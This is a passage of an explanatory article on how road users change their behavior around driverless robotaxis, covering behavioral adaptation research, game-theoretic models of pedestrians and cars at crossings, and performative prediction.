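# How road users change their behavior around robotaxis after deployment

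## What changes on the road when driverless cars arrive

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself with no human driver on board, within set limits of place and conditions. Riders hail it through a phone app. Several companies run commercial services in the United States and China, and the largest American one is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. As pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers learn how these cars behave, some change their own behavior. They hang back, wave, cross in front with less care, or deliberately get in the way. These reactions affect safety because a robotaxi's crash rate depends on the people around it as well as on its software.

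### The vehicle and its limits

SAE International, a standards body, defines levels of driving automation from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2, which includes many driver-assistance systems in private cars, the car steers and brakes but a person must watch the road the whole time. Robotaxis are Level 4, meaning the system does all the driving within stated conditions and needs no human to take over. *Learning for deployment of robotaxis at scale* (Skogsmo and Beiker, 2025), a study for Sweden's road research institute, uses "robotaxi" in this sense and distinguishes robotaxis from automated shuttles, which are usually slower and follow fixed routes.

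A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather conditions its makers designed it for. The area where a company offers rides can be smaller, and it can grow or shrink. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026, until the end of July. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides again in November, after California barred its cars from freeways.

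When a robotaxi cannot continue because of a fault or a situation its software cannot resolve, it enters a minimal risk condition. This is a safe state, usually a stop, which may be at the curb or in a traffic lane. Nobody on board can move the car. Skogsmo and Beiker report that every known robotaxi service therefore keeps a link to a control center, whose staff can help with problems such as unexpected road works. In California, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car in the third quarter of 2026, about one for every 200 miles. These stops were not necessarily minimal risk conditions, but the two must look much alike to a driver waiting behind the car.

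### Scale in late 2026

By the start of December 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with no human at the wheel and were adding 4 million a week, according to Stumpf's InsideEVs article *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. For spring 2025, Skogsmo and Beiker put the total at a little over 80 million kilometers (50 million miles), most of it in Phoenix, with a fleet of about 1,500 cars giving some 250,000 paid rides a week. Waymo now gives more rides than that in California alone. Using data from the state's Public Utilities Commission, Hubbard counts 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week. Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* put the total for all cities at more than half a million a week.

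Waymo began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Other companies also matter to the evidence. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, was Waymo's closest competitor until October 2023, when one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later gave up the business. Amazon's Zoox runs a vehicle with no steering wheel, and Pony.ai operates in several Chinese cities.

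People in Phoenix have had years to get used to the cars and people in Denver about three months, so any national figure averages over very different amounts of experience. The cars are also often empty. Waymo's cars carried no rider for 47.9% of the 33.3 million miles they drove in California in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% the quarter before, so someone who blocks a robotaxi there has a fair chance of blocking an empty one.

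### Behavioral adaptation

Traffic researchers call such reactions behavioral adaptation, which is a change in road users' behavior that follows a change to the road system and that the designers of the change did not intend. The definition comes from the OECD's 1990 *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System*, for which an international expert group reviewed how people respond to safety improvements. *It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025) applies it to people who meet driverless cars in traffic.

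The definition covers everyone on the road, including people who never use the thing that changed, and includes careful reactions as well as reckless ones. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a literature review (Vrolix, 2006), notes that researchers mostly study the harmful kind. The definition also doesn't specify how large the effect is. In one study the review covers, Norwegian drivers sped up and paid less attention once a road had lights, but the lights still did far more good than the faster driving did harm.

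The best-known case of drivers adapting to a safety device comes from a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl examined anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so that the car can still steer when the driver brakes hard. They chose this device because it had done well in tests and was not yet widespread. They wanted to check a strong prediction of risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people adjust their behavior until the risk they feel matches the risk they accept. If so, a device that doesn't change the accepted risk will not reduce accidents in the long run, because drivers will respond to the extra safety by taking more risks.

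Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with and without anti-lock brakes. They gathered accident data from 1981 to 1983, then data on acceleration, driving behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. According to Vrolix's summary of the results, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more traffic conflicts, meaning situations in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of the company's accident records, the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated,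 including paying less attention because they felt safer.

Random assignment strengthens the study because it rules out the possibility that reckless drivers had chosen the better brakes. The accident result is weaker. The study may have found no drop in accidents because drivers cancelled the whole benefit, or because the fleet had too few accidents to reveal a modest one. The observations of driving style also date from later years than the first accident counts. The pattern did not appear in an experiment published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. People drove six instrumented cars for two months each, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without, and the type of brake made no significant difference to any measure of driving. A month may be too short to learn what better brakes allow, or ordinary motorists may have less reason than taxi drivers to exploit them. The safest reading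 of the Munich study is that drivers changed how they drove, and by enough to matter.

Anti-lock brakes also affected people in other cars. Vrolix describes an analysis of crashes in five American states in which, on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. This is probably because they could stop in a shorter distance than the cars behind them. The problem is greater with robotaxis, because they have no driver to adapt and other people have to do all the adapting.

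### What testing before launch takes for granted

Before launch, developers test their cars in simulations, on closed tracks, and on public roads with a trained person behind the wheel. They can then compare the results with the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Most of this work relies on the assumption that other people will behave around the new car as they do around human drivers.

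In a simulation that replays recorded traffic, a pedestrian who waits at the curb is waiting for a human driver who might not have stopped. Once that pedestrian has learned that a robotaxi reliably stops, the recording no longer shows what they will do. Road tests with someone in the driver's seat are closer to real service, but people outside can see that person and make eye contact, which they can't do with a driverless car. Nordhoff and colleagues found that human operators on board contributed to the impression that the cars were safe and predictable, and that eye contact was the most common signal between road users and human drivers.

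Anti-lock brakes had done well in tests before the Munich study began, and those tests may have been accurate. But they did not show how drivers would behave once they had learned what the brakes let them do, and the Munich drivers who had the brakes went faster and took curves more sharply. With robotaxis the learning could go further, because cars in one fleet run much the same software, so a cyclist who discovers how one of them responds has learned something about the rest.

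### Five reactions

Words like "acceptance" and "bullying" lump together several behaviors around robotaxis. Five of these need separate names because they have different causes and will probably change in different ways over time.

A novelty effect is a reaction that comes from unfamiliarity, such as a pedestrian stopping to wave at the empty driver's seat, and it should fade as people see more robotaxis. Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 52 people in American cities with driverless cars. Waving and gawking were among the most common behaviors interviewees reported, along with taking extra care and letting the car go first. Novelty can make a change look safer than it will turn out to be. Vrolix recounts that when Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, deaths and injuries dropped sharply at once, apparently because drivers felt at risk and took care.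 Accident rates returned to their earlier levels within a year.

Habituation is the weakening of a reaction through repeated exposure. For example, a pedestrian who used to look up when a robotaxi passed no longer does after a few weeks. Habituation is easy to mistake for learning a new way to behave, because behavior levels off in both cases. *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs* (Mbelekani and Yang, 2023) reviews studies of drivers learning to use automated systems. In one, most drivers felt comfortable with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, after about two weeks or 2,800 kilometers. In another, drivers' understanding of the system and trust in it had settled by the fifth use. Mbelekani and Yang expect the timing to differ for pedestrians, who meet the car from outside. A pedestrian who has only got used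 to robotaxis goes back to crossing as they would in front of any car, while one who has learned something settles on a different way of crossing. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know how the same people behave around human drivers.

Exploitation means taking right of way or a short gap because the robotaxi is expected to give way. For example, a driver who would wait for a human in the next lane pulls in front of a Waymo, expecting it to brake. Some of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed described people cutting the cars off, slowing them down, and crossing recklessly in front of them. The interviews establish that this happens but not how often, since nine of the 52 participants came through an online forum for self-driving enthusiasts or its members' social circles, and all were describing their experiences from memory. Exploitation should grow with experience,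 at least until everyone who wants to do it knows that it works. Mbelekani and Yang similarly argue that if a system is easy for drivers to learn, it may also be easy for them to learn to misuse.

Exploitation would show up in traffic data as smaller accepted gaps (the distance or time between vehicles that a driver or pedestrian judges large enough to move into) and more cut-ins (lane changes that put one vehicle directly in front of another). Researchers often grade the danger of such moments by time to collision, the seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course.

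Obstruction is deliberately stopping or trapping a robotaxi, whether as protest, prank or attack. Stumpf reports that Denver police believe one man egged Waymo's cars about 30 times after the service opened there in September 2026, sometimes blocking them with his Toyota or with traffic cones. The district attorney's office said it did not think he had committed a crime, because he had done no damage. Waymo objected that it had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 to clean them. Because one person can cause many incidents, incident counts can overstate the number of hostile people. Obstruction differs from exploitation in its aim. A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi wants to get ahead, and its braking is a side effect, whereas the man in Denver was partly trying to stop the cars. A driver who slows down in front of a robotaxi to see what it does could fit either category.

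Organized opposition tries to change the rules that govern the service. Residents who petition their city council to keep a robotaxi depot off their street, for example, may still drive and cross the road as before. Some opponents also block cars as a tactic, which counts as obstruction too. Opposition can grow even as people come to behave normally around the cars, so a survey of attitudes is a poor guide to behavior at crosswalks.

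### Kinds of evidence

Simulator and test-track experiments can show whether people act differently toward a car because they believe it drives itself, since the experimenter controls how the car moves. Experiments on public roads test whether that difference carries over to real traffic and lasts beyond the first few encounters. Recorded traffic can show whether gaps and cut-ins differ around robotaxis in ordinary use, and crash records can show whether any difference leads to collisions. Case reports establish that something can happen, and how, but give little evidence of how often. Surveys and complaints show what people believe, resent and say they do.

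## Game theory of pedestrians and drivers facing a car that always yields

A pedestrian who weighs the time saved by crossing now against the chance of a collision will cross more readily in front of a car that stops more reliably, so pedestrians can exploit such a car without malice. Researchers can use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to predict who goes first. Transport researchers had done this for driverless cars well before robotaxis were common.

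### Chicken at the crosswalk

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk. Each can keep moving or yield, so an encounter has four possible outcomes.

| | Car keeps going | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | Collision, by far the worst outcome for both | Pedestrian goes first |
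| **Pedestrian waits** | Car goes first | Both lose time |

The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. Each side most wants to go first, but would much rather wait than collide. If both stop, they lose a little time working out who moves.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone, and this game has two simple ones. In one, the pedestrian crosses and the car stops. The pedestrian has no reason to wait for a car that is stopping, and the car would cause a collision by driving on. In the other, the pedestrian waits and the car goes. The pedestrian would be hit by stepping out, and the car has no reason to stop for someone who is waiting. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with odds that make the other side's two options equally good. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) analyzes a related crossing game in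 which, for some payoffs, the car slows three times in four and the pedestrian crosses half the time. With those odds, in one encounter out of eight, the pedestrian would walk out in front of a car that keeps its speed. This is not a forecast for real streets, but it suggests how dangerous a crossing can be when neither side knows who will give way.

The same payoffs can lead to different equilibria, depending on what pedestrians and drivers expect of each other. American law gives pedestrians priority at crosswalks, but in most places they let cars go first, Millard-Ball told an interviewer for UC Santa Cruz. In Manhattan, drivers expect pedestrians to assert their right of way and usually slow down. Elsewhere the pedestrian has to guess "the odds of survival", a phrase from his article quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. A human driver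 will probably stop but could be distracted or drunk, and the pedestrian has far more to lose, so in Millard-Ball's model the pedestrian lets a human driver go first. When he replaced the human driver with a self-driving car, the pedestrian crossed and the car stopped.

In the game of chicken, a player wins by convincing the other that they won't swerve. People familiar with robotaxis know that the cars stop for a person in the road, so a pedestrian can step out expecting the car to stop, which is the equilibrium that favors the pedestrian. This advantage depends as much on the car's reputation as on its behavior. People would still let an equally cautious car go first if they wrongly believed it was reckless.

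Millard-Ball limits the claim to places where the car can see far enough, and is moving slowly enough, to stop in time. At a crosswalk, some of the behavior the model predicts is just pedestrians using the right of way they already had. The same reasoning applies mid-block, where they may not have the right of way.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Millard-Ball. Suppose that crossing now is worth 1 unit to a pedestrian, that waiting is worth 0, and that a collision costs 10,000. If *q* is the chance that the car fails to stop, the average value of crossing is

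$$(1 - q) \times 1 - q \times 10{,}000$$

which is positive only if *q* is below about 1 in 10,000. If human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 encounters, crossing is worth about −9 and the pedestrian waits. If robotaxis fail once in a million, crossing is worth about 0.99 and the pedestrian crosses.

If the pedestrian can't tell robotaxis from human-driven cars, the relevant chance of a failure is the average over all the cars on the road, which falls below 1 in 10,000 only once about 90% of them are robotaxis. That share depends almost entirely on the human drivers, so making the robotaxis perfectly safe would hardly change it. If human drivers failed only once in 5,000 encounters, a share of about 50% would be enough. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball's article cautions that people who can't identify the automated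 cars may keep waiting until they are sure that a car has seen them.

If robotaxis are easy to recognize, pedestrians benefit from crossing in front of them as soon as they are deployed, even if the city has only a few. Waymo's cars have conspicuous roof sensors, so exploitation could start soon after a launch. Pedestrians don't need to recognize the cars very reliably. By the same arithmetic, someone who misidentifies one car in 12 still gains on average by crossing, but the risk in front of that one car is a thousand times what they think. A mechanism like this may partly explain why researchers writing in Autonomous Vehicle International expect trouble during the transition. In their simulations, inconsistency between automated and human-driven cars could even lead to more crashes.

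A pedestrian who steps out in front of a robotaxi on a two-way road may meet a human driver in the far lane, and then the chance of a failure is again 1 in 1,000. In this example, we should therefore expect more exploitation on narrow or one-way streets than on wide ones while robotaxis are rare.

A car is also more likely to fail to stop when the gap is shorter. The pedestrian in the example accepts any gap at which the chance of this is below 1 in 10,000. A robotaxi that brakes sooner and more reliably than a human driver stays below that level at shorter gaps, so the pedestrian accepts shorter gaps, and the shortest one they accept is as risky as it was in front of a human driver. This resembles risk homeostasis, the theory that Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested on Munich taxi drivers, but the effect is weaker. Most of the gaps a pedestrian takes are longer than the shortest one they would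 accept, and at those gaps the better braking still reduces the risk.

Drivers who pull out in front of a robotaxi face the same kind of choice as pedestrians, with less to lose. If a driver loses 500 units in a low-speed bump instead of 10,000, pulling out is worthwhile whenever the chance that the other car fails to brake is below about 1 in 500. The driver would therefore already pull out in front of a human driver whose chance of failing to brake is 1 in 1,000. Robotaxis would change what drivers do only at tighter gaps, where human drivers fail to brake more often. Finding out whether drivers do take those gaps requires recorded traffic. Millard-Ball expects automated cars to cut in front of each other as well, because the car behind will brake, which could make congestion worse.

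Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, built a fuller version of the game, in which a cyclist at a crossing meets a vehicle that may or may not drive itself. They scored each outcome, such as −500 for a cyclist hit while riding and 20 for one who rides across while the vehicle stops. Against an automated car, the cyclist always rides and the car always stops. Against a human driver, in the mixed equilibrium, the cyclist yields about 94% of the time and the driver stops about 97% of the time. Collisions in their simulation fell as the share of automated cars rose, but that follows almost directly from the assumption that automated cars always stop. The payoffs are guesses, and they imply an unrealistically high collision rate of about one in 590 encounters with a human driver. The model is therefore more useful for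 the direction of the change than for its size.

### The freezing robot

If enough people cross in front of robotaxis, the cars will barely move in a busy downtown. Researchers often call this the freezing robot problem, but the phrase originally described a planning failure in robots that move through crowds. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) explain that above a certain level of complexity, the planning software classifies every path ahead as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

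One reason a robot can freeze in a dense crowd is that its software can't be sure where each person will go, so it allows for many possible paths, and together these cover all the free space. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that even a robot with a perfect forecast of everyone's path could freeze if its software had no model of how people and robots cooperate, for example by making room for each other. In the crowd experiments in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, a planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one with it. At densities near one person per square meter, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely.

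A robot freezes in a crowd because its software underestimates how far people will accommodate it, so the software should predict more accommodation. That fix would not work for a robotaxi that pedestrians exploit. The car is stuck because they have correctly judged how far it will accommodate them, so a prediction that they will make room would be wrong.

### The case for a small credible threat

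Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, approached the second problem by replacing the single choice in chicken with a series of choices. In their model, Sequential Chicken, a pedestrian and a car approach a collision point at right angles. On each turn, both sides move at the same time, either one square (slow) or two squares (fast). Lost time costs a little and a collision costs a lot. If the car is *y* squares from the collision point and the pedestrian is *x* squares from it, the value *v* of their position is the value of a small game whose four outcomes are the positions they could reach next:

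$$v(y,x) = \text{value of} \begin{pmatrix} v(y-1,\,x-1) & v(y-1,\,x-2) \\ v(y-2,\,x-1) & v(y-2,\,x-2) \end{pmatrix}$$

In the game's payoff matrix, the rows are the car's choices and the columns are the pedestrian's. Neither side can stop completely, so every game ends with someone passing or with a collision. A computer can therefore solve the game by working backward from those endings.

In the solution Soni and Fox (2026) describe in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, each side becomes more likely to slow down as the two get closer, with the chance on any one turn rising toward one half. Once one slows and the other doesn't, the faster one passes first and the game ends. The chance that someone has yielded gets very close to certainty without reaching it, so a small chance of collision always remains. Fox and his co-authors found that this chance is unavoidable when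 both sides play optimally and can signal only by their position. If the car were certain to yield in the end, a pedestrian would do best to keep walking every time.

Camara and Fox (2022) conclude in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* that a car whose only options are to yield or drive on must carry some small probability of a collision to get through a stream of pedestrians. Human drivers already pose this threat without trying to. The threat is stronger from a heavy vehicle, because in versions of the model where a crash is worse for one side, that side yields more often. Camara and Fox note that this can make buying an SUV rational for a driver in a hurry.

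The argument is sound as game theory, but the number of people hurt would depend on how many fail to respond to the threat. In the worked example, a car that failed to stop slightly more than once in 10,000 encounters would deter every pedestrian who knew the odds. If everyone knew them, nobody would step out or get hurt. But real streets have children, drunk people and people looking at their phones, who might not respond to the threat. If a fleet met a million pedestrians a day and one in a hundred stepped out regardless, it would hit about one person a day. These numbers are again illustrative, but no operator could run a service that hit people at anything like that rate.

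Camara and Fox call deliberate collisions undesirable and unethical. They add that a court might see programming them as premeditation, which could make a death murder instead of manslaughter. They propose replacing this rare, terrible penalty with a mild, frequent one. The equations work the same way if the car makes pedestrians uncomfortable by coming too close. The anthropologist Edward Hall put the boundary of personal space at about 1.2 meters. Other penalties under discussion include horns and jets of water. The legal status of even small penalties is unclear, since engineers rarely design machines to be unpleasant to passers-by. A milder option is for the car to take its turn promptly when it has the right of way. Waymo has moved in this direction by driving more assertively, which in principle threatens nobody who follows the rules.

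Camara and Fox also work out when a pedestrian has to rely on the car to stop. If the car is far away, the pedestrian can get clear before it arrives. If it is very close, nobody can prevent a collision. In between is what they call the trust zone, where the car can still stop but the pedestrian can't get out of the way. A car that reacts faster has a wider trust zone, because it travels less far before it starts to brake. Suppose a car two meters wide is moving at 8 meters per second (18 mph) on a dry road, and a pedestrian is walking at 1.4 meters per second. The pedestrian can get clear if the car is more than about 11.4 meters away. A car that reacts in half a second can stop in about 8.7 meters, which leaves a trust zone nearly 3 meters deep. A car that takes a full second to react needs about 12.7 meters, so it has no trust zone. Quick reactions prevent collisions, but they also create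 distances at which a pedestrian can step out and rely on the car to stop.

Soni and Fox tested the Sequential Chicken model with a small, real automated vehicle that carries one passenger. Each of 27 people crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 meters per second, and the passenger held a switch that cut the power when released. Pedestrians had to match the vehicle's slow speed by putting one foot in each floor tile. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. Between four meters and one meter from the meeting point, people became more likely to yield as they got closer, roughly as the model predicts. Within the last meter, the model predicts that pedestrians yield about half the time, but nearly all of them yielded.

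The model fitted participants' behavior best when it treated a collision as being as bad as a three-second delay. Nobody would treat a real collision that lightly. Camara and Fox report about the same figure for an earlier laboratory experiment in which pairs of people walked toward each other. In virtual reality, however, people acted as if no saving of time could justify a collision. The estimate seems to depend mainly on how dangerous the set-up feels, so designers can't use it to work out how large a threat a real car would need to pose.

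The exceptions in Soni and Fox's experiment may be more informative than the fit. Three crossings ended in an emergency stop, and the participants involved all said they had been deliberately testing the person holding the switch and would not have pushed so hard without that safeguard. This is exploitation on a very small scale, because they pushed knowing that something would stop the vehicle. Experiments with repeated encounters can show whether people who do not know this at the start learn it.

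It is also doubtful that people on real roads play equilibrium strategies. Kalantari and colleagues (2023) concluded that encounters between drivers and pedestrians at crossings without signals do not match the Nash equilibrium. Millard-Ball's basic prediction could still hold, because it requires only that people cross more often when they expect the car to stop. The proposal for a carefully measured threat is more doubtful, because it depends on people responding to small probabilities roughly as the model predicts.

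### Other reasons to wait

The worked example has so far given the pedestrian only one reason to wait, fear of a collision. Changing Lanes' transport commentary *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* says that law, custom and risk together keep order on city streets. Someone who crosses against traffic may get a ticket, a honk or a rude gesture even if every car stops. In the example, if embarrassment lowers the pedestrian's payoff from crossing by 1 unit or more, crossing is never better than waiting, however safe the car is. This could be true of many people, since crossing without waiting usually saves only a few seconds.

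Robotaxis probably weaken this restraint as well, because they have no driver to offend and often no passenger to delay. The law is also getting weaker. Changing Lanes notes that Virginia, Denver, California and New York City have all decriminalized jaywalking since 2020. It still suggests that manners could curb the exploitation of robotaxis, which it compares to smoking in restaurants, a habit that became shameful as well as illegal. It reports early signs of similar disapproval in San Francisco, but its evidence is little more than a video.

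Michieli and Badia's model gives some support to the idea that penalties and manners have to work together. They added a fine of 15 for crossing out of turn and raised the cyclist's payoff for yielding to an automated car from 3–5 to 15–18, because under the new rules waiting was the right thing to do. With both changes, the only equilibrium is for the cyclist to yield and the automated car to go. Neither change is enough by itself. With the fine but the old payoffs for yielding, riding across in front of a stopping car would be worth 5, against 3 for waiting. With the new payoffs but no fine, it would be worth 20, against 15. The model also assumes that every offender pays the fine, which no city comes close to achieving.

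Some pedestrians also doubt that the car has seen them. Beutler (2018), a planner, raised this after a self-driving test car killed a woman in Arizona that year. The car had detected her before it hit her, and Beutler explains that such cars have to ignore objects that are unlikely to be human, or they would brake for every drifting shopping bag. A pedestrian's decision depends on how often they believe the car fails. To be reasonably confident that robotaxis fail less than once in 10,000 encounters, a person would need to see about 30,000 stops without a failure, so those who step out after a few dozen good experiences are trusting the car much more than their own evidence justifies. Most people will therefore judge mainly by reputation, by watching others cross and by the news, and one well-publicized death could make many of them cautious again.

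### Whether slower streets are a loss

For a passenger, Millard-Ball wrote, riding through a city where pedestrians can cross at will would be like driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds. He expected this to slow automated cars in dense centers, hold back their adoption, and shift some trips to walking and cycling. That would limit the problem, because as people gave up on slow robotaxis there would be fewer of them to block. He did not present his result mainly as a problem, and he thought cities could respond by creating more streets for pedestrians and moving passenger drop-offs to the edges of commercial districts. Land now used for parking could be put to other uses.

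He also described a worse outcome, in which cities keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, putting up fences and cracking down on jaywalkers. Arnold (2018), a transport researcher at the University of Sydney, describes the same two paths and compares the fences to the jaywalking laws of a century ago, which helped clear people out of the way of the first cars. Millard-Ball told a UC Santa Cruz interviewer that there was "no set destiny", and that forcing pedestrians into tunnels could discourage walking.

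Changing Lanes argues that accepting slower traffic would be a mistake. Buses, ambulances and deliveries use the same streets, and a parent hurrying to a daycare pickup doesn't want a car that stops for everyone. The objection is strongest on main roads. On a residential street or in a shopping district, where few vehicles need to hurry, the delay does little harm and pedestrians gain a good deal. The total delay also depends on how many people are walking. The transport planner David Fields, interviewed alongside Millard-Ball, expected cars to come to a complete stop in places like lower Manhattan and the French Quarter of New Orleans. In a suburb where hardly anyone walks, the same cars would seldom have to yield.

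## Performative prediction as a formal model of surroundings that react

In the game of chicken, pedestrians learn to respond to a car that always behaves the same way. In practice the company behind the car responds too. It records how people behave around its robotaxis, trains new software on the recordings and puts it on the road, and people then get used to the new version. The theory of performative prediction, which dates from 2020, describes such loops. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan. The bank then charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

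Economists worried about this long before machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts could not be valid, because people would act on them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and plot the outcome against the forecast that caused it. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, the curve runs unbroken from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. The proof doesn't show how to find that point or whether its outcome is good.

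### The distribution map

Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, and training minimizes the model's average loss, a measure of how bad its errors are. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, a function that takes the deployed model's parameters θ (the numbers that training sets) and returns D(θ), the distribution of the data once people have responded to that model. For a robotaxi, θ could be one version of the software, and D(θ) the behavior of drivers and pedestrians who have got used to it.

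The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here *Z* is an observation and ℓ is the loss. The model appears twice in the formula because it affects both the predictions and the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a company can therefore lower the risk by learning, which means fitting people's current behavior better, or by steering, which means moving people toward behavior that is easier to predict.

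A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of any model, when each is scored on the data its own deployment produces. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. In symbols:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

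A company can test for stability by retraining on its latest data and seeing whether the model changes. It can't test for optimality this way, since its data don't show what people would do around a different model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that certifying a model as optimal would require comparing every possible model on the data each one produces.

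### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues use a coin flip to show that the stable and the optimal model can differ. Before each flip, the forecaster sees a signal *x*, either +1 or −1, and gives ½ + θ*x* as the chance of heads. The true chance is ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*, where μ is the strength of the signal and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect on the coin. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

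A stable forecast has to match the true chance, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). To find the optimal forecast, add the coin's own unpredictability to the squared error in the stated odds. The sum is

$$PR(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{4} - 2\mu\theta + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and the signal is +1. A forecaster who ignores the feedback gives a 70% chance of heads, but the true chance is then 74%. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches the true chance. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the true chance is then only 77%. Overstating the chance of heads makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which gives the optimal forecast an average loss of 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable forecast.

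### When retraining settles down

The obvious way to deal with feedback is to keep retraining. The company deploys a model, collects the data that result, finds the best model for those data, deploys that one, and so on. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model if people's reaction is weak enough compared with two properties of the loss:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly people react. If two models differ by a distance *d*, the data they produce differ by at most ε*d*. The distance between two sets of data is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, counting how much has to move and how far.
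- The smoothness β limits how much the data can tilt the loss. If an observation changes by some amount, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's parameters changes by at most β times that amount.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss. Its slope rises by at least γ for every unit the parameters move, like the side of a bowl, so there is one lowest point and a small tilt can't move it far.

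Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β. To see why, take two deployed models a distance *d* apart. Their data differ by at most ε*d*, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βε*d*. Since each slope rises by at least γ per unit, the two lowest points can be at most βε*d*/γ apart. One round of retraining therefore multiplies any difference between two models by εβ/γ or less. If one of the two is the stable model, which retraining doesn't change, the distance of the other from it after *k* rounds is

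$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|$$

If the factor is one half, ten rounds cut the error about a thousandfold. The stable model is then also near the optimal one, at most 2*L*ε/γ away if the loss changes at most *L* times as fast as the data.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any of the conditions doesn't hold. In one example, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1, the retrained forecast of 1 produces an outcome of 0, and the cycle never ends. No stable forecast exists, though ½ is optimal. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) shows that γ/β is also the exact threshold for gradient descent, the standard training method, which improves a model in small steps.

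### A robotaxi example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose drivers who cut in front of a human driver leave an average gap of 10 m, and a new robotaxi predicts the same gap. When someone cuts in at about the predicted distance, the robotaxi makes room without honking or braking hard. Drivers learn how it reacts, and on average they leave 3 m plus half the predicted gap. After each round, the company sets the predicted gap to the average it has just observed.

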